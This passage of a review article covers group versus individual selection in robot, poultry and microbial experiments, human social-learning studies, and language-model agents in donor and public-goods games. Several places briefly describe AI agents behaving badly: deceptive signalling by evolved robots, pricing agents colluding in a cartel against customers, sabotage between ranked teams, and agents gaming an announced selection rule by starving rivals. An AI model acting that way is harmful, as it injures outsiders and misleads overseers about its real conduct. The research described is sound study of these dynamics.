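| 4 and 0 | 67% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

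Scoring by group favours contributors only if some groups contain more of them than others. When everyone in a group behaves alike, contributors spread even under individual scoring. A designer who wants contributors to spread can therefore change either the level of selection or the make-up of the groups.

Biologists disagree about how distinct these two options are. *Price's equation made clear* treats group selection and kin selection, which works through effects on relatives, as two descriptions of one process. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (van Veelen, 2020) replies that not all group selection is kin selection, and that the standard condition for kin selection sometimes predicts the wrong direction of change. The robot experiments below do not depend on who is right, because they vary the level of selection and the make-up of the groups separately.

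### How many groups cooperation needs

Groups can also compete without anyone scoring them. In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, Traulsen and Nowak (2006) model m groups, each with at most n members. A cooperator pays c to give another member of its group a benefit b. Agents reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and their offspring stay in the group. When a group outgrows its limit, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and a random group elsewhere dies out. Selection favours cooperation if

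b/c > 1 + n/m

This means a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a mutant whose behaviour has no effect on scores. The condition assumes that payoffs affect reproduction only weakly, splits are rare, n and m are large, and nobody moves between groups. For a cooperator to take over, its descendants must first spread through their own group, at a disadvantage of about c for roughly n steps. Their group must then replace the others, with an advantage of b − c for roughly m steps. Cooperation has a net advantage if m × (b − c) exceeds n × c, which rearranges to the condition above.

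Many small groups are therefore better for cooperation than a few large ones. If 1,000 agents form 100 groups of ten, the benefit must be 1.1 times the cost, but if they form ten groups of a hundred, it must be 11 times the cost. Migration makes cooperation harder, because each migrant that a typical group sends out during its lifetime adds one to the required ratio of benefit to cost.

In this model, groups die out at random. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) makes less fit groups more likely to die out and finds that cooperation then needs a substantially lower ratio of benefit to cost. A developer who withdraws the weakest teams comes closer to the 2016 model.

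### Honest and deceptive signals

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated 100 colonies of ten robots for 500 generations. The robots searched for food in an arena where food and poison gave off the same red light, and they could tell the two apart only at close range. They could also emit blue light. Emitting it carried no direct penalty, but attracting others to the food put a robot at a disadvantage because only eight of the ten could feed at once.

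The experiment used truncation selection. In one regime the best 200 of the 1,000 robots became parents, and in the other all the robots in the best 20 colonies did. Some colonies consisted of ten clones and others of ten unrelated robots. Floreano and colleagues ran each of the four combinations of selection regime and colony type 20 times and repeated them with the blue lights disabled.

Colonies were more efficient with working lights in three of the four combinations. When whole colonies of clones were selected, robots signalled near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight, and they usually responded appropriately. Signalling near the food produced a higher average score (260 against 197), but none of the eight runs with poison signals switched to it in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have disrupted the colony's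 communication. Selecting whole colonies therefore favoured honest signals but could leave a colony with the less efficient of the two conventions.

Deception evolved only when the robots were unrelated and selected individually. In all 20 runs under these conditions, robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of those runs they still approached blue light. These colonies did worse than those without working lights. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots initially flashed at random, so blue light was most common where they crowded around the food, and approaching it helped robots find food. Once robots had evolved to approach blue light, flashing elsewhere drew competitors away. In a separate test, robots forced to flash at random evolved an attraction to blue light, which supports the first half of this explanation. The deception required no intent, since each robot's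 controller had only 30 adjustable connections.

### Credit for shared work

Individual selection can also discourage teamwork when nobody records who did the work. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compared the same four combinations under proportional selection. The experiment simulated 100 teams of ten robots for 300 generations, with 20 runs for each combination and task. The robots moved tokens to one wall of an arena. One robot could move a small token and earn a point for itself, while a large token required at least two robots and earned a point for every member of the team.

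When the arena contained both small and large tokens, a large token earned the team ten points and a small one earned it one. Unrelated robots selected individually still collected mostly small tokens, while robots under the other three combinations collected mostly large ones. An individual robot earned one point from either kind, but it could move a small token alone, and a large one gave it no lead over its team-mates.

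Waibel and colleagues then gave five points to each of the two robots that moved a large token and nothing to the other eight. The team still earned ten points in total, but unrelated robots selected individually now evolved to collect mostly large tokens. At generation 300, the experimenters went back to rewarding all the robots equally. By generation 500, the robots were again collecting mostly small tokens, and team performance had fallen significantly.

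Better credit for individual work can therefore replace some of the benefit of team selection, but it did not replace all of it here. With accurate credit and equal numbers of genomes tested, unrelated robots still performed worse than clones in both tasks that involved large tokens. Waibel and colleagues suggest that coordination was harder for the unrelated robots because each had nine different partners, who changed every generation.

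### Harm between cage-mates

Hens in a shared cage can injure one another, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who selects the best individual layers may therefore also select birds that do well at their cage-mates' expense. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed each family of hens with the same father in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family. The results changed greatly between the second and sixth generations:

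| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. At the original laying rate, a hen living 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, a speed that surprised Muir.

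In the sixth generation, mortality was 9.1% in an unselected line housed one bird to a cage, so the selected hens survived together about as well as hens living alone. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of selecting groups rather than individuals, because Muir had no line in shared cages that was selected bird by bird, and the cage-mates were also relatives.

*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a trial in which breeders selected two lines of Japanese quail for body weight while restricting their feed. For one line they considered only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and for the other they also counted its effect on its cage-mates. Over 23 cycles, the line selected for both effects gained about half a gram per cycle. The other line gained no weight, and deaths among its birds increased. In that line, selection had improved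 the birds' effects on their own growth but worsened their effects on one another.

Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, then compared cages of relatives with randomly filled cages. Selection that took account of group performance added 1.30 grams per cycle in the cages of relatives and 0.13 grams in the random cages. Mortality was 6.6% among relatives and 8.5% in the random cages. The researchers calculated from their genetic estimates that basing just 20% of the selection score on group performance could achieve nearly the best possible result.

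Group selection can work without the relatedness that helped with the quail. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reviews experiments in which researchers selected randomly formed groups of flour beetles for larger or smaller populations. Selecting groups changed population size in both directions, while selecting individuals did not.

### Slower progress on individual skill

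Team selection is wasteful when agents can do the task alone. Waibel and colleagues also ran a task with only small tokens, which a robot could handle by itself. Unrelated robots did best under individual selection and worst under team selection, because team selection eliminated good robots in bad teams and let bad robots in good teams reproduce.

A simple calculation shows how much more slowly skill can improve when teams are selected instead of individuals. Suppose agents' skill follows a normal distribution, offspring inherit it in full, and a team's score is the average skill of its ten members. Keeping the best 20% of individuals raises average skill by 1.4 standard deviations in one generation. Keeping the best 20% of randomly formed teams raises it by only 0.44, because strong and weak members offset each other and the teams differ little. Teams of clones differ as much as individuals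 do, so keeping the best 20% of them also raises average skill by 1.4.

A different drawback of clone teams is that they test fewer variants. In the token experiments, 1,000 robots carried 1,000 different genomes in mixed teams but only 100 in clone teams. When Waibel and colleagues gave both kinds of team the same number of genomes and tested each genome equally often, mixed teams under individual selection lost their advantage in the small-token task. They recommend using many clone teams.

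When teams are made up of clones, the selection rule determines whether selecting individuals gives a different result from selecting teams. Suppose each robot in a team of ten clones scores 6, while in a team of ten clones of another kind, five robots score 10 and five score 0. Under proportional selection, the steady kind has 60 of the 110 points whether the designer scores robots or teams. If only the better team reproduces, the steady kind wins, but if only the best five robots reproduce, the variable kind wins.

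The two robot experiments gave different results on how much this matters in practice. Waibel and colleagues found no significant difference between the levels of selection when they repeated their clone experiments with truncation at 30%. Floreano and colleagues kept the top 20% and found that clones performed better when selection was by colony, even without working lights. Both the tasks and the cut-offs differed, so either could explain the discrepancy.

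### Selecting whole populations

Groups may also keep evolving between rounds of scoring. In *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution*, Lalejini, Dolson and colleagues (2022) simulated this for laboratory microbes, using 96 populations of up to 1,000 self-copying computer programs. In each cycle, the programs reproduced and mutated for about 25 to 35 generations. The researchers then chose parent populations and started each new population from a small sample of its parent.

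A population's score depended on how many of its programs performed each of 18 computations. The computations took time a program could have spent copying itself, so selection within populations worked against the behaviour the experimenters wanted. They compared five selection methods, including two forms of truncation, over 2,000 cycles, with 50 runs of each.

All five methods produced a better best population than choosing parents at random or letting every population continue, but no population performed all 18 computations. A separate test selected individual programs, and in 47 of 50 runs the best method produced one that could do all 22 computations. Lalejini and colleagues caution that the two settings are not directly comparable, but they conclude that whole populations were harder to steer.

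Lexicase selection performed best in both settings. To choose each parent, it takes the tasks in random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first task, then the best of those on the next, until one remains. A specialist can therefore become a parent when its task comes early. Copying the best population, keeping the top 10% and holding tournaments all rely on total scores and preserved much less variety. Choosing fewer parents does not fully explain this difference, since tournaments chose about 50 different populations per cycle and lexicase selection only about 12.

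Truncation can quickly reduce the variety in a small set of groups. Lalejini and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment that kept the top 25% of bacterial communities. After six generations, every community descended from a single one. In another of their own simulations, where the computations also helped individual programs reproduce, letting every population continue produced a wider range of computations across the 96 populations than tournaments or either form of truncation did.

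### Scoring teams of AI agents

The split between and within groups applies to AI agents because it depends only on how scores lead to copying. If a developer copies the better of the two groups in the first example, the developer also copies that group's one free rider. Free riders can spread again if the developer later gives more work to the team members with the best individual records. Crediting each agent accurately for its contribution would help. Software logs can record each agent's actions, but they do not always show which action made the team succeed.

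In this section, AI agents count as clones if they have the same version of whatever the developer selects. Agents that run the same model are not necessarily clones. The agents in the arithmetic market, for example, shared a model but differed in their prompts, and selection acted on the prompts. Clones on a team have no reason to compete with each other to be copied, but they may share weaknesses and fail together.

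Cooperation within a team can come at the expense of outsiders. In *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, Zhang and Perc (2016) simulated groups that sometimes came into conflict. The strategy that took over resisted exploitation within its group and contributed fully, which helped the group outperform others. In the earlier example of three competing firms, a developer who scored the pricing agents on joint profit would select for the cartel's output, which could hurt customers. Ranking teams against each other can also reward sabotage between them, as ranking individuals does.

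The speed of change in these experiments is a poor guide to how quickly AI agents will change. The robots began with random controllers and changed through blind mutation, whereas language models begin with behaviour learned from human text, and a developer can rewrite their instructions or retrain them. The hens improved because they differed genetically in how they affected their cage-mates. If all the available AI agents treat their team-mates the same way, scoring by team cannot improve that treatment until someone produces a variant that behaves differently. The 20% weight on group performance does not transfer to AI agents either, because it came from genetic estimates for one population of quail.

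## Cultural evolution: models and experiments on people who copy the successful

In the breeding experiments, an experimenter chose which robots or birds became parents, whereas people who learn from one another each choose whom to copy. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how behaviour spreads through social learning, describe these choices with simple copying rules and test the rules on paid volunteers. The results are relevant to AI agents because people often pick an agent after seeing whose set-up did well.

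### Three copying rules

Payoff-biased copying means imitating successful people. Prestige-biased copying means imitating people whom others already respect, watch or copy. Conformist copying means adopting the most common behaviour disproportionately often, so if 60% of people do something, more than 60% of learners adopt it.

The usual equation for conformity comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985):

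change in share = D × x × (1 − x) × (2x − 1)

Here x is the behaviour's share of the population and D, between 0 and 1, is the strength of conformity. The equation with D at 1 describes learners who each look at three random people and do what most of them do. The chance that at least two of the three show the behaviour is x³ + 3x²(1 − x), and subtracting x gives the equation. A behaviour with a 60% share then rises to 64.8%. When D is smaller, learners follow the majority of three only some of the time and otherwise copy one person at random.

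The last factor is positive when the share is above half and negative when it is below. Payoffs do not appear in the equation, so conformity makes the majority behaviour more common whatever its payoff.

### How conformity can preserve a costly norm

Suppose following a norm costs 2 points and everyone in the group shares the benefits equally, so anyone who breaks the norm earns 2 points more than anyone who follows it. If payoffs span a range of 10 points, a follower who meets a breaker switches 20% of the time under Schlag's rule, and breakers never switch. The norm's share therefore changes by −0.2 × x × (1 − x) per round. Now let learners use Schlag's rule half of the time and follow the majority of three the other half. Averaging the two changes gives

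change in share = x × (1 − x) × (x − 0.6)

| Share following the norm | At the start | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-biased copying only | 90% | 78% | 57% | 15% |
| Half payoff-biased, half conformist | 90% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Half payoff-biased, half conformist, lower start | 55% | 45% | 18% | 0% |

Conformity outweighs the cost as long as more than 60% of people follow the norm. It would protect a harmful norm equally well, and it also keeps out new norms. Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) point out in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* that conformity makes it very hard for any behaviour, including cooperation, to spread while it is rare.

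The less people lose by following a norm, the less conformity is needed to sustain it. If they lose nothing, the threshold falls to 50%, and even a slight tendency to conform is enough to keep the behaviour common. In Axelrod's metanorms game, being willing to punish has no disadvantage once nobody defects, so vengefulness drifts. Conformity could stop the drift, but only if learners could see who was willing to punish, which is difficult when there is nobody to punish.

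### When copying between groups spreads a cooperative norm

Payoff-biased copying erodes a costly norm within a group, but comparisons with another group can spread it. Suppose followers earn 8x − 2 and breakers earn 8x, where x is the share of followers in their own group. Everyone earns 6 in a group where all follow the norm and 0 in a group where none do. Under Schlag's rule, a breaker from the group without the norm who looks at a follower from the other group adopts the norm 60% of the time. A follower who looks at a breaker from the group without the norm keeps following it, because the breaker earns less.

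How far the norm spreads depends on how often people compare payoffs with people outside their own group. In this example, half of all decisions are still conformist, and everyone in the first group is assumed to keep following the norm. If 20% of the second group's payoff comparisons are with the first group, the norm stops spreading once 11% of the second group follows it. At 40%, it stops at 26%. Above about 45%, the share of followers passes the point where conformity begins to help the norm spread, and the whole group adopts it.

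Payoff-biased copying can therefore spread a cooperative norm if the norm makes whole groups better off, people compare themselves with outsiders often enough, and something keeps the norm from eroding in the groups that have it. In this example conformity prevents the erosion, though punishment could do so instead. Without either, people who break the norm would spread through the first group before the second had adopted it. A company that compares its agents' combined results with those of other companies might adopt a cooperative set-up for this reason, but a user who compares one assistant with a colleague's on the same project might copy the free rider.

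### Copying people with prestige

Prestige lets learners choose whom to copy without judging success themselves. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* (2020) describes a 100-question quiz in which 225 people could copy one another's answers. Nobody copied 91 of them, while five were copied more than 40 times each. When information about success was available, most groups had one person whom the others copied more than ten times. Participants copied little overall, and only 19 did so on more than half of the questions.

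*The Big Man Mechanism* (2015) proposes that prestige can foster cooperation and produce leaders who act for their group. The public goods game described earlier shows one way this could happen. In a group of four, contributing one unit returns only half a unit to the contributor. But if a leader's contribution prompts each of the others to contribute with probability p, the leader gets back 0.5 × (1 + 3p) units on average, which is a net gain when p is above one third. In a group of 64, p must exceed 49%. The followers still lose by contributing, and they would copy a selfish leader just as readily.

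Learners may also care how a person became successful. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* (2020) models people who choose whom to copy based on both how much others earn and whether they earn it by socially approved means. Under this rule, free riders can earn the most and still attract few imitators.

### People who watch earnings and people who watch the majority

Van den Berg and colleagues tested whether people's choice of information affects how much they cooperate. They first put 200 people, mostly students, into groups of five to play several games of 20 rounds each. Before each decision, participants could pay a small fee to see up to four pieces of information about the others. In 87% of requests, they asked either for the last decisions of all four other group members or for the decisions and earnings of two of them. Of the 145 people who requested information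 in all three social games, 69 consistently attended to decisions and 23 to earnings.

A month later, van den Berg and colleagues brought 160 of them back and sorted them into groups of five. Sixteen groups were made up of people who attended to decisions, eight of people who attended to earnings, and eight of a mix. One of the games was a social dilemma. The experiment's supplement gives the payoffs before they were scaled up for the second session: a cooperator lost 8 points and gave each of the other four members 12 points. Defectors earned 20 points more on average than cooperators in the same group, but because of random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, a cooperator came out ahead in about a quarter of comparisons.

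Groups that attended to decisions cooperated significantly more and earned more. Judging by the test statistic, group type accounted for about a quarter of the variation in cooperation among the 32 groups. People who had just looked at earnings tended to switch if the opposite choice had paid much better, whether they had been cooperating or defecting. Since defection usually paid better, this made them more selfish.

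Among people who looked at decisions, cooperators were more likely to keep cooperating when they saw more cooperators, but defectors switched to cooperation 35% of the time regardless of how many cooperators they saw, so these people did not behave like the conformists in the equation. Their groups ended up with intermediate levels of cooperation instead of settling on one behaviour. The result therefore supports the claim that copying success reduces cooperation, but it does not show that conformity preserves it.

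The experiment grouped people by what they had chosen to look at, so people in the two kinds of group may also have differed in other ways. In the first round, before anyone had seen any information, Van den Berg and colleagues found cooperation rates of 36% and 35% in the two kinds of group. But with only 80 and 40 people in them, the comparison could have missed a real difference of up to about 19 percentage points. More persuasively, a simulation that used the observed responses to each kind of information reproduced the gap in cooperation.

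### How information about earnings affects contributions

Experimenters can avoid the sorting problem by deciding what participants see. In *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* (2017), Burton-Chellew and colleagues had people contribute between 0 and 20 units to a public good. They gave 288 participants no information between rounds. In several other conditions, with 48 participants each, they gave people information about their own group. In eight further conditions, with 24 participants each, they gave people other kinds of social information.

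Social information never raised contributions and usually lowered them. By the final round, the median contribution was below 3 units in every condition with information and zero in five of the eight social-learning conditions. Contributions were lowest when participants could see how successful people behaved. Participants preferred copying these people, who contributed less, to copying common behavior.

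In this experiment, Burton-Chellew and colleagues also found that people who contributed unusually little tended to contribute more in the next round even when they had no information at all. High and low contributors can therefore move towards the average without trying to match anyone, so this movement alone doesn't show conformity.

People may also learn to keep their money without copying others. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West used data from 237 published games to compare two explanations for falling contributions, that altruists stop contributing when others let them down or that people start out confused and learn from their own earnings. The rate of decline fitted the second explanation better. Most experiments show people their own earnings and others' decisions together, so Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated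 these two kinds of information among 616 participants in Switzerland. Their paper, *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, also concluded that self-interested learning matters more. A fall in contributions is therefore weak evidence of imitation unless the experiment also compares people who can and cannot see others' success.

*Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* (2021) found a smaller role for copying. In an online social dilemma, participants' contributions fitted payoff-biased copying better than prestige-biased or conformist copying. However, simulations suggested that participants' general inclinations were a more likely cause of the cooperation. Payoff bias has the best support of the three rules in these experiments, but it explains only part of what people do.

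### How people switch strategies

Most models assume a particular formula for copying. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, tried to measure how people copy. They arranged 400 students in groups of 16 on a four-by-four grid whose edges wrapped around. For 25 rounds, each student chose whether to cooperate or defect with all four neighbours, then saw each neighbour's choice and earnings. Cooperating with a neighbour cost 10 cents and gave that neighbour 30 cents. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while ten got new ones each round.

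In the groups with fixed neighbours, 62% of early decisions matched the rule of copying the best performer nearby. The mismatches shrank by about 4% per round, implying a fall from 38% of decisions to about 15% by the end. Traulsen and colleagues also examined how the chance of switching depended on the earnings of the best-performing neighbour who had made the opposite choice. The pairwise imitation rule fitted best with a selection strength of 1.2 when earnings were measured in euros. This would be about 1.9 on the scale that Willis and colleagues used for AI assistants, where scores run from 0 to 1, and is nearly twice the strength they assumed.

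The table compares that curve with separate curves for cooperators and defectors, calculated from the fitted values.

| Neighbour's earnings minus own | Pairwise rule, strength 1.2 | Cooperators who switch | Defectors who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −€1 | 23% | 36% | 14% |
| €0 | 50% | 53% | 31% |
| +€1 | 77% | 69% | 55% |

As the pairwise rule assumes, a larger gap in earnings made switching more likely, and people sometimes copied those who had earned less. But the rule treats all strategies alike, and defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators. Even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as the player, leaving no alternative to copy, cooperators switched 28% of the time and defectors 25%. The figure for cooperators comes from only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for defectors. Simulations usually have far lower rates of such spontaneous switching, or mutation. Lichocki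 and colleagues, for example, used a rate of one in a thousand.

Frequent switching makes it hard for clusters of cooperators to last. Cooperation began at about 70% and declined to similar levels whether neighbours were fixed or changing. The benefit of cooperating may also have been too small for the grid to help. It was three times the cost, but with four neighbours, the network models described earlier require more than four times the cost under death-birth updating and more than six times under imitation.

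Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, raised the ratio to five and ran the game for 50 rounds on the same kind of grid. They showed 80 players their neighbours' choices and earnings, and 64 players only the choices. Cooperation fell from 50% to around 30% within about ten rounds in both conditions, and the overall levels did not differ significantly. In a separate regression, players who saw earnings had 28% lower odds of cooperating, but the regression treated each player's 50 decisions as independent observations.

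The difference in how people switched is clearer. In Grujić and Lenaerts's regression, a neighbour's ten-point lead multiplied the odds of switching by 1.9 among players who could see it, and by 1.3 even among those who could not. Leads tend to go with other things that players could see, such as how many neighbours cooperated, so part of the slope that Traulsen and colleagues measured probably reflects something other than copying success. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the individual decisions of 400 players in the same design in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, and Grujić and Lenaerts describe the sign of imitation there as very weak.

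The pairwise rule is a reasonable first approximation to human copying if the model also includes frequent spontaneous switching. But its selection strength should not come directly from the human data, because the fitted value may include responses unrelated to success.

### Copying in markets

Laboratory tests of Vega-Redondo's theorem, in which firms copy the most profitable firm, have had mixed results. Grujić and Lenaerts cite one experiment that found such imitation and another that did not. They also describe a 2007 experiment by Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, in which people imitated when they learned how their direct competitors had done, and did so more when the difference in profit was larger. Information about people in the same role in other markets did not have this effect. If that holds more widely, cooperative norms would be harder to spread between groups, because their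 spread depends on people copying outsiders.

Imitation can also change how much risk people take. On copy-trading platforms such as eToro, investors can see how others have performed and automatically copy a chosen trader's trades. In *Copy trading*, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018) recreated this with 176 participants in Heidelberg. Each participant picked one of four assets, all with a starting price of 100, and could sell at any point over 40 periods. The safest asset never changed in price. Each period, the riskiest was equally likely to rise by 10% or fall by 3%, but it also had a 4% chance of crashing permanently to 50.

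Participants knew these odds and could simulate the risky assets as often as they liked. The riskiest asset was worth 118 on average if held to the end, less than the two assets with intermediate risk (122 and 127). It avoided a crash only about 20% of the time, but if it did and rose as often as it fell, it ended at 366. A ranking by profit therefore tends to put the asset's lucky holders at the top, much as a strict cut-off favours agents with variable scores.

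Everyone first chose an asset alone. For the second choice, 80 participants again decided alone, 48 saw a ranking of those 80 people's first results, and 48 saw the ranking and could also copy someone on it. The choices listed in the *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (2019), together with the paper's totals, give these shares for the riskiest asset:

| Chose the riskiest asset | Decided alone | Saw the ranking | Saw the ranking and could copy |
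|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 15% | 23% | 31% |
| Second choice | 32.5% | 48% | 65% |

The 65% includes participants who copied someone who had held the riskiest asset in the first round. Of the 17 people who copied someone, 15 copied such a person and 12 copied the top earner. Cautious people were more likely to copy, which Apesteguia and colleagues call ironic, but this finding comes from only 48 participants.

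They conclude that copy trading leads to excessive risk-taking. It plausibly does increase risk-taking, but probably by less than the second choices suggest. Before seeing any ranking, the group that could copy already chose the riskiest asset about twice as often as the group that decided alone. Comparing the increases in the share choosing that asset, instead of the final shares, gives an effect of about 7.5 percentage points for the ranking and 16 for the ranking with copying. In one earlier experiment reviewed in the paper, information about others encouraged risky choices, but in another it led to safer portfolios.

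Differences in which of others' results people saw may explain some of this disagreement. In the group that could copy, 29% looked only at the top five results and never saw how badly the riskiest asset could turn out. In the earlier experiment that produced safer portfolios, participants may have been more aware of outcomes that had not happened. A public list of successful AI set-ups could hide risk in the same way as the ranking if it omits people who used the same set-ups and failed.

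Copying a person can also bring a different behaviour from the one that succeeded. Copiers received the results of the second choice made by the person they copied, and the top earner had by then switched to a moderately risky asset. That asset did well, so the group that could copy earned the most on average, even though most copiers had picked someone with a record of taking the greatest risk. Someone who adopts an AI service because it worked for a colleague may likewise get different behaviour if the provider has since changed the model.

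Twelve of the 17 copiers chose the same person, so those 12 also shared that person's luck. Copying is similarly concentrated on real platforms. In data that Apesteguia and colleagues collected in May 2018, only 1.25% of eToro's 193,701 ranked users had any copiers. Across four platforms, the top 5% of copied traders accounted for 61% to 93% of all copying relationships, so one popular trader's bad month could cause losses in thousands of accounts at once.

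## Experiments with language-model agents in social dilemmas

Researchers could only partly observe why the people in those experiments copied one another. With language-model agents, experimenters set the copying rule themselves and can read the strategies that spread. They have tried truncation, pairwise imitation and a version of proportional selection, but in different games and with different models.

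### Truncation in a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes gave 12 agents 10 units each and had them play 12 rounds of the donor game. The donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, so they could not repay a donor directly, but they could respond to reputation. Each donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had last given away, what the recipient of that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

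After each generation, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores, and then each wrote its own strategy. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models, for ten generations per run. All agents in a population used the same model.

Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Newer models have long replaced these 2024 ones, so the ranking matters less now than the finding that the same selection rule in the same game led to more cooperation with one model and less with another.

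Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of the five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population that starts below some threshold of generosity will end up defecting, as in the stag hunt. The results fit this explanation, but five runs are weak evidence for it. If starting generosity had no influence, the three successful runs would have the three highest starting values by chance one time in ten.

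Generosity is risky in this game because agents survive by rank. A donor gives up resources, and a competitor for one of the six places receives twice that amount. Generous agents therefore survive only if others give them more than they give free riders, which requires information about one another. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record from three steps to one, cooperation grew less with Claude, and the modest gains with Gemini disappeared. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 made no qualitative difference.

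In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer than they did without it. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65%, with little effect on their resources. Claude agents punished in 0.06%, yet cooperation grew in more of their runs than without the option. That rate amounts to about four punishments across the 7,200 encounters in five runs, too few to have disciplined many free riders. The threat of punishment may have been enough, since the prompt warned agents that others could punish them too. With so few runs, chance could also explain the improvement.

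Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, criticise this design for relying on central records and having a fixed end. They prove that self-interested agents who know when a donor game will end should never give. Nobody can reward the last donation, so nobody should make it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier donation. However, Vallinder and Hughes did not tell the agents how many rounds there were. Selection could still have favoured a strategy of giving nothing in round 12, the final round, because agents using it would have finished richer, but ten generations left little time for that.

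### Did selection make the agents more generous?

Truncation may explain little of the rise in generosity. In the most successful Claude run, average donations grew by 4.35% per generation. But survivors had been more generous than the eliminated agents in only six generations, about as often as expected by chance. Vallinder and Hughes call truncation's effect quite weak.

They also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Such a mutation bias could explain both trends. Newcomers make up half of each generation, so if selection had no effect and survivors did not change, newcomers who gave about 8.7% more than survivors would produce the whole rise in the Claude run.

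Testing this would require comparing newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population, which Vallinder and Hughes left to later work. Pilgrim and colleagues added the neutral condition to their arithmetic market with this problem in mind.

The agents' instructions also stated that the best-performing half would survive. An agent could therefore adjust to truncation before any agent was removed, for instance by giving less to keep rivals poor. An experiment that announces its selection rule measures both the agents' response to the announcement and the effect of selection.

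### Pairwise imitation among 512 users

Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies under either "collective" instructions, such as to be altruistic, or "selfish" ones, such as to be opportunistic. Each model then turned its strategies into short programs, 512 for each attitude and game. The simulated users ran these programs, so the selection process required no further calls to the models in later generations.

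The users played three games in groups of 4 or 64, for 20 rounds each: the public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group give up 1 unit each. In the common-pool game, agents harvest a stock that regrows, but a single round in which everyone harvests intensively destroys it permanently.

After four games, each user applied the pairwise imitation rule. A user who copied a peer adopted the peer's model and attitude but drew a new program from the set for that combination. In each generation, each user's attitude had a 0.25% chance of changing at random, and so did the user's model. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times, for 2,000 generations each, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

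The table shows the percentage of users with a collective attitude, followed by welfare, where 0% is the worst possible group total and 100% is the best.

| Game and group size | Strength 0.25 | Strength 1 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53%, welfare 71% | 40%, welfare 65% | 18%, welfare 49% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 26%, welfare 67% | 18%, welfare 57% | 24%, welfare 56% |
| Common pool, 4 | 61%, welfare 83% | 56%, welfare 91% | 12%, welfare 94% |
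| Public goods, 64 | 23%, welfare 19% | 11%, welfare 4% | 4%, welfare 1% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 24%, welfare 26% | 9%, welfare 23% | 3%, welfare 24% |
| Common pool, 64 | 36%, welfare 24% | 19%, welfare 15% | 6%, welfare 8% |

Random mutation alone would keep the collective share at 50% on average. At strength 1, selection therefore worked against collective users in every case except the common-pool game with groups of four. In groups of 64, selfish users dominated all three games and welfare was low.

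### How strong the selection was

With scores between 0 and 1 and a strength of 1, the chance of copying a better performer is at most about 73%. The limit is 56% at strength 0.25 and 98% at strength 4.

Most comparisons were far from these limits. In the public goods game, an agent that always keeps its unit outscores one that always contributes by an average of 0.25 in groups of four and 0.33 in groups of 64, if both have similar groupmates. At strength 1, these gaps lead to copying 56% and 58% of the time, only slightly above chance.

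The real programs' scores were even closer together, because many "collective" programs stop contributing when others stop. A typical one from GPT-5.4 Mini contributes in the first round, then keeps its unit as long as fewer than half of the group contribute. In a group of 64 defectors, this lowers its score by less than 2% of the range of possible scores.

The copying curve is almost a straight line over gaps this small, so the net flow of users is roughly proportional to the difference in average scores, as under Schlag's rule and the replicator equation. Willis and colleagues used pairwise imitation, but their users behaved much like a population under slow proportional selection with some added randomness.

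Changing the strength therefore mainly changed the balance between selection and mutation. Suppose selfish users in the public goods game with groups of 64 always had a lead of 0.04. In a large population, imitation and mutation would then balance when 29%, 11% and 3% of users were collective at strengths of 0.25, 1 and 4, respectively. The simulations gave 23%, 11% and 4%. A small, constant disadvantage for collective users can explain most of the change, and the few collective users at strength 4 probably remained because mutation kept producing new ones.

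### When selfish agents preserve the common pool

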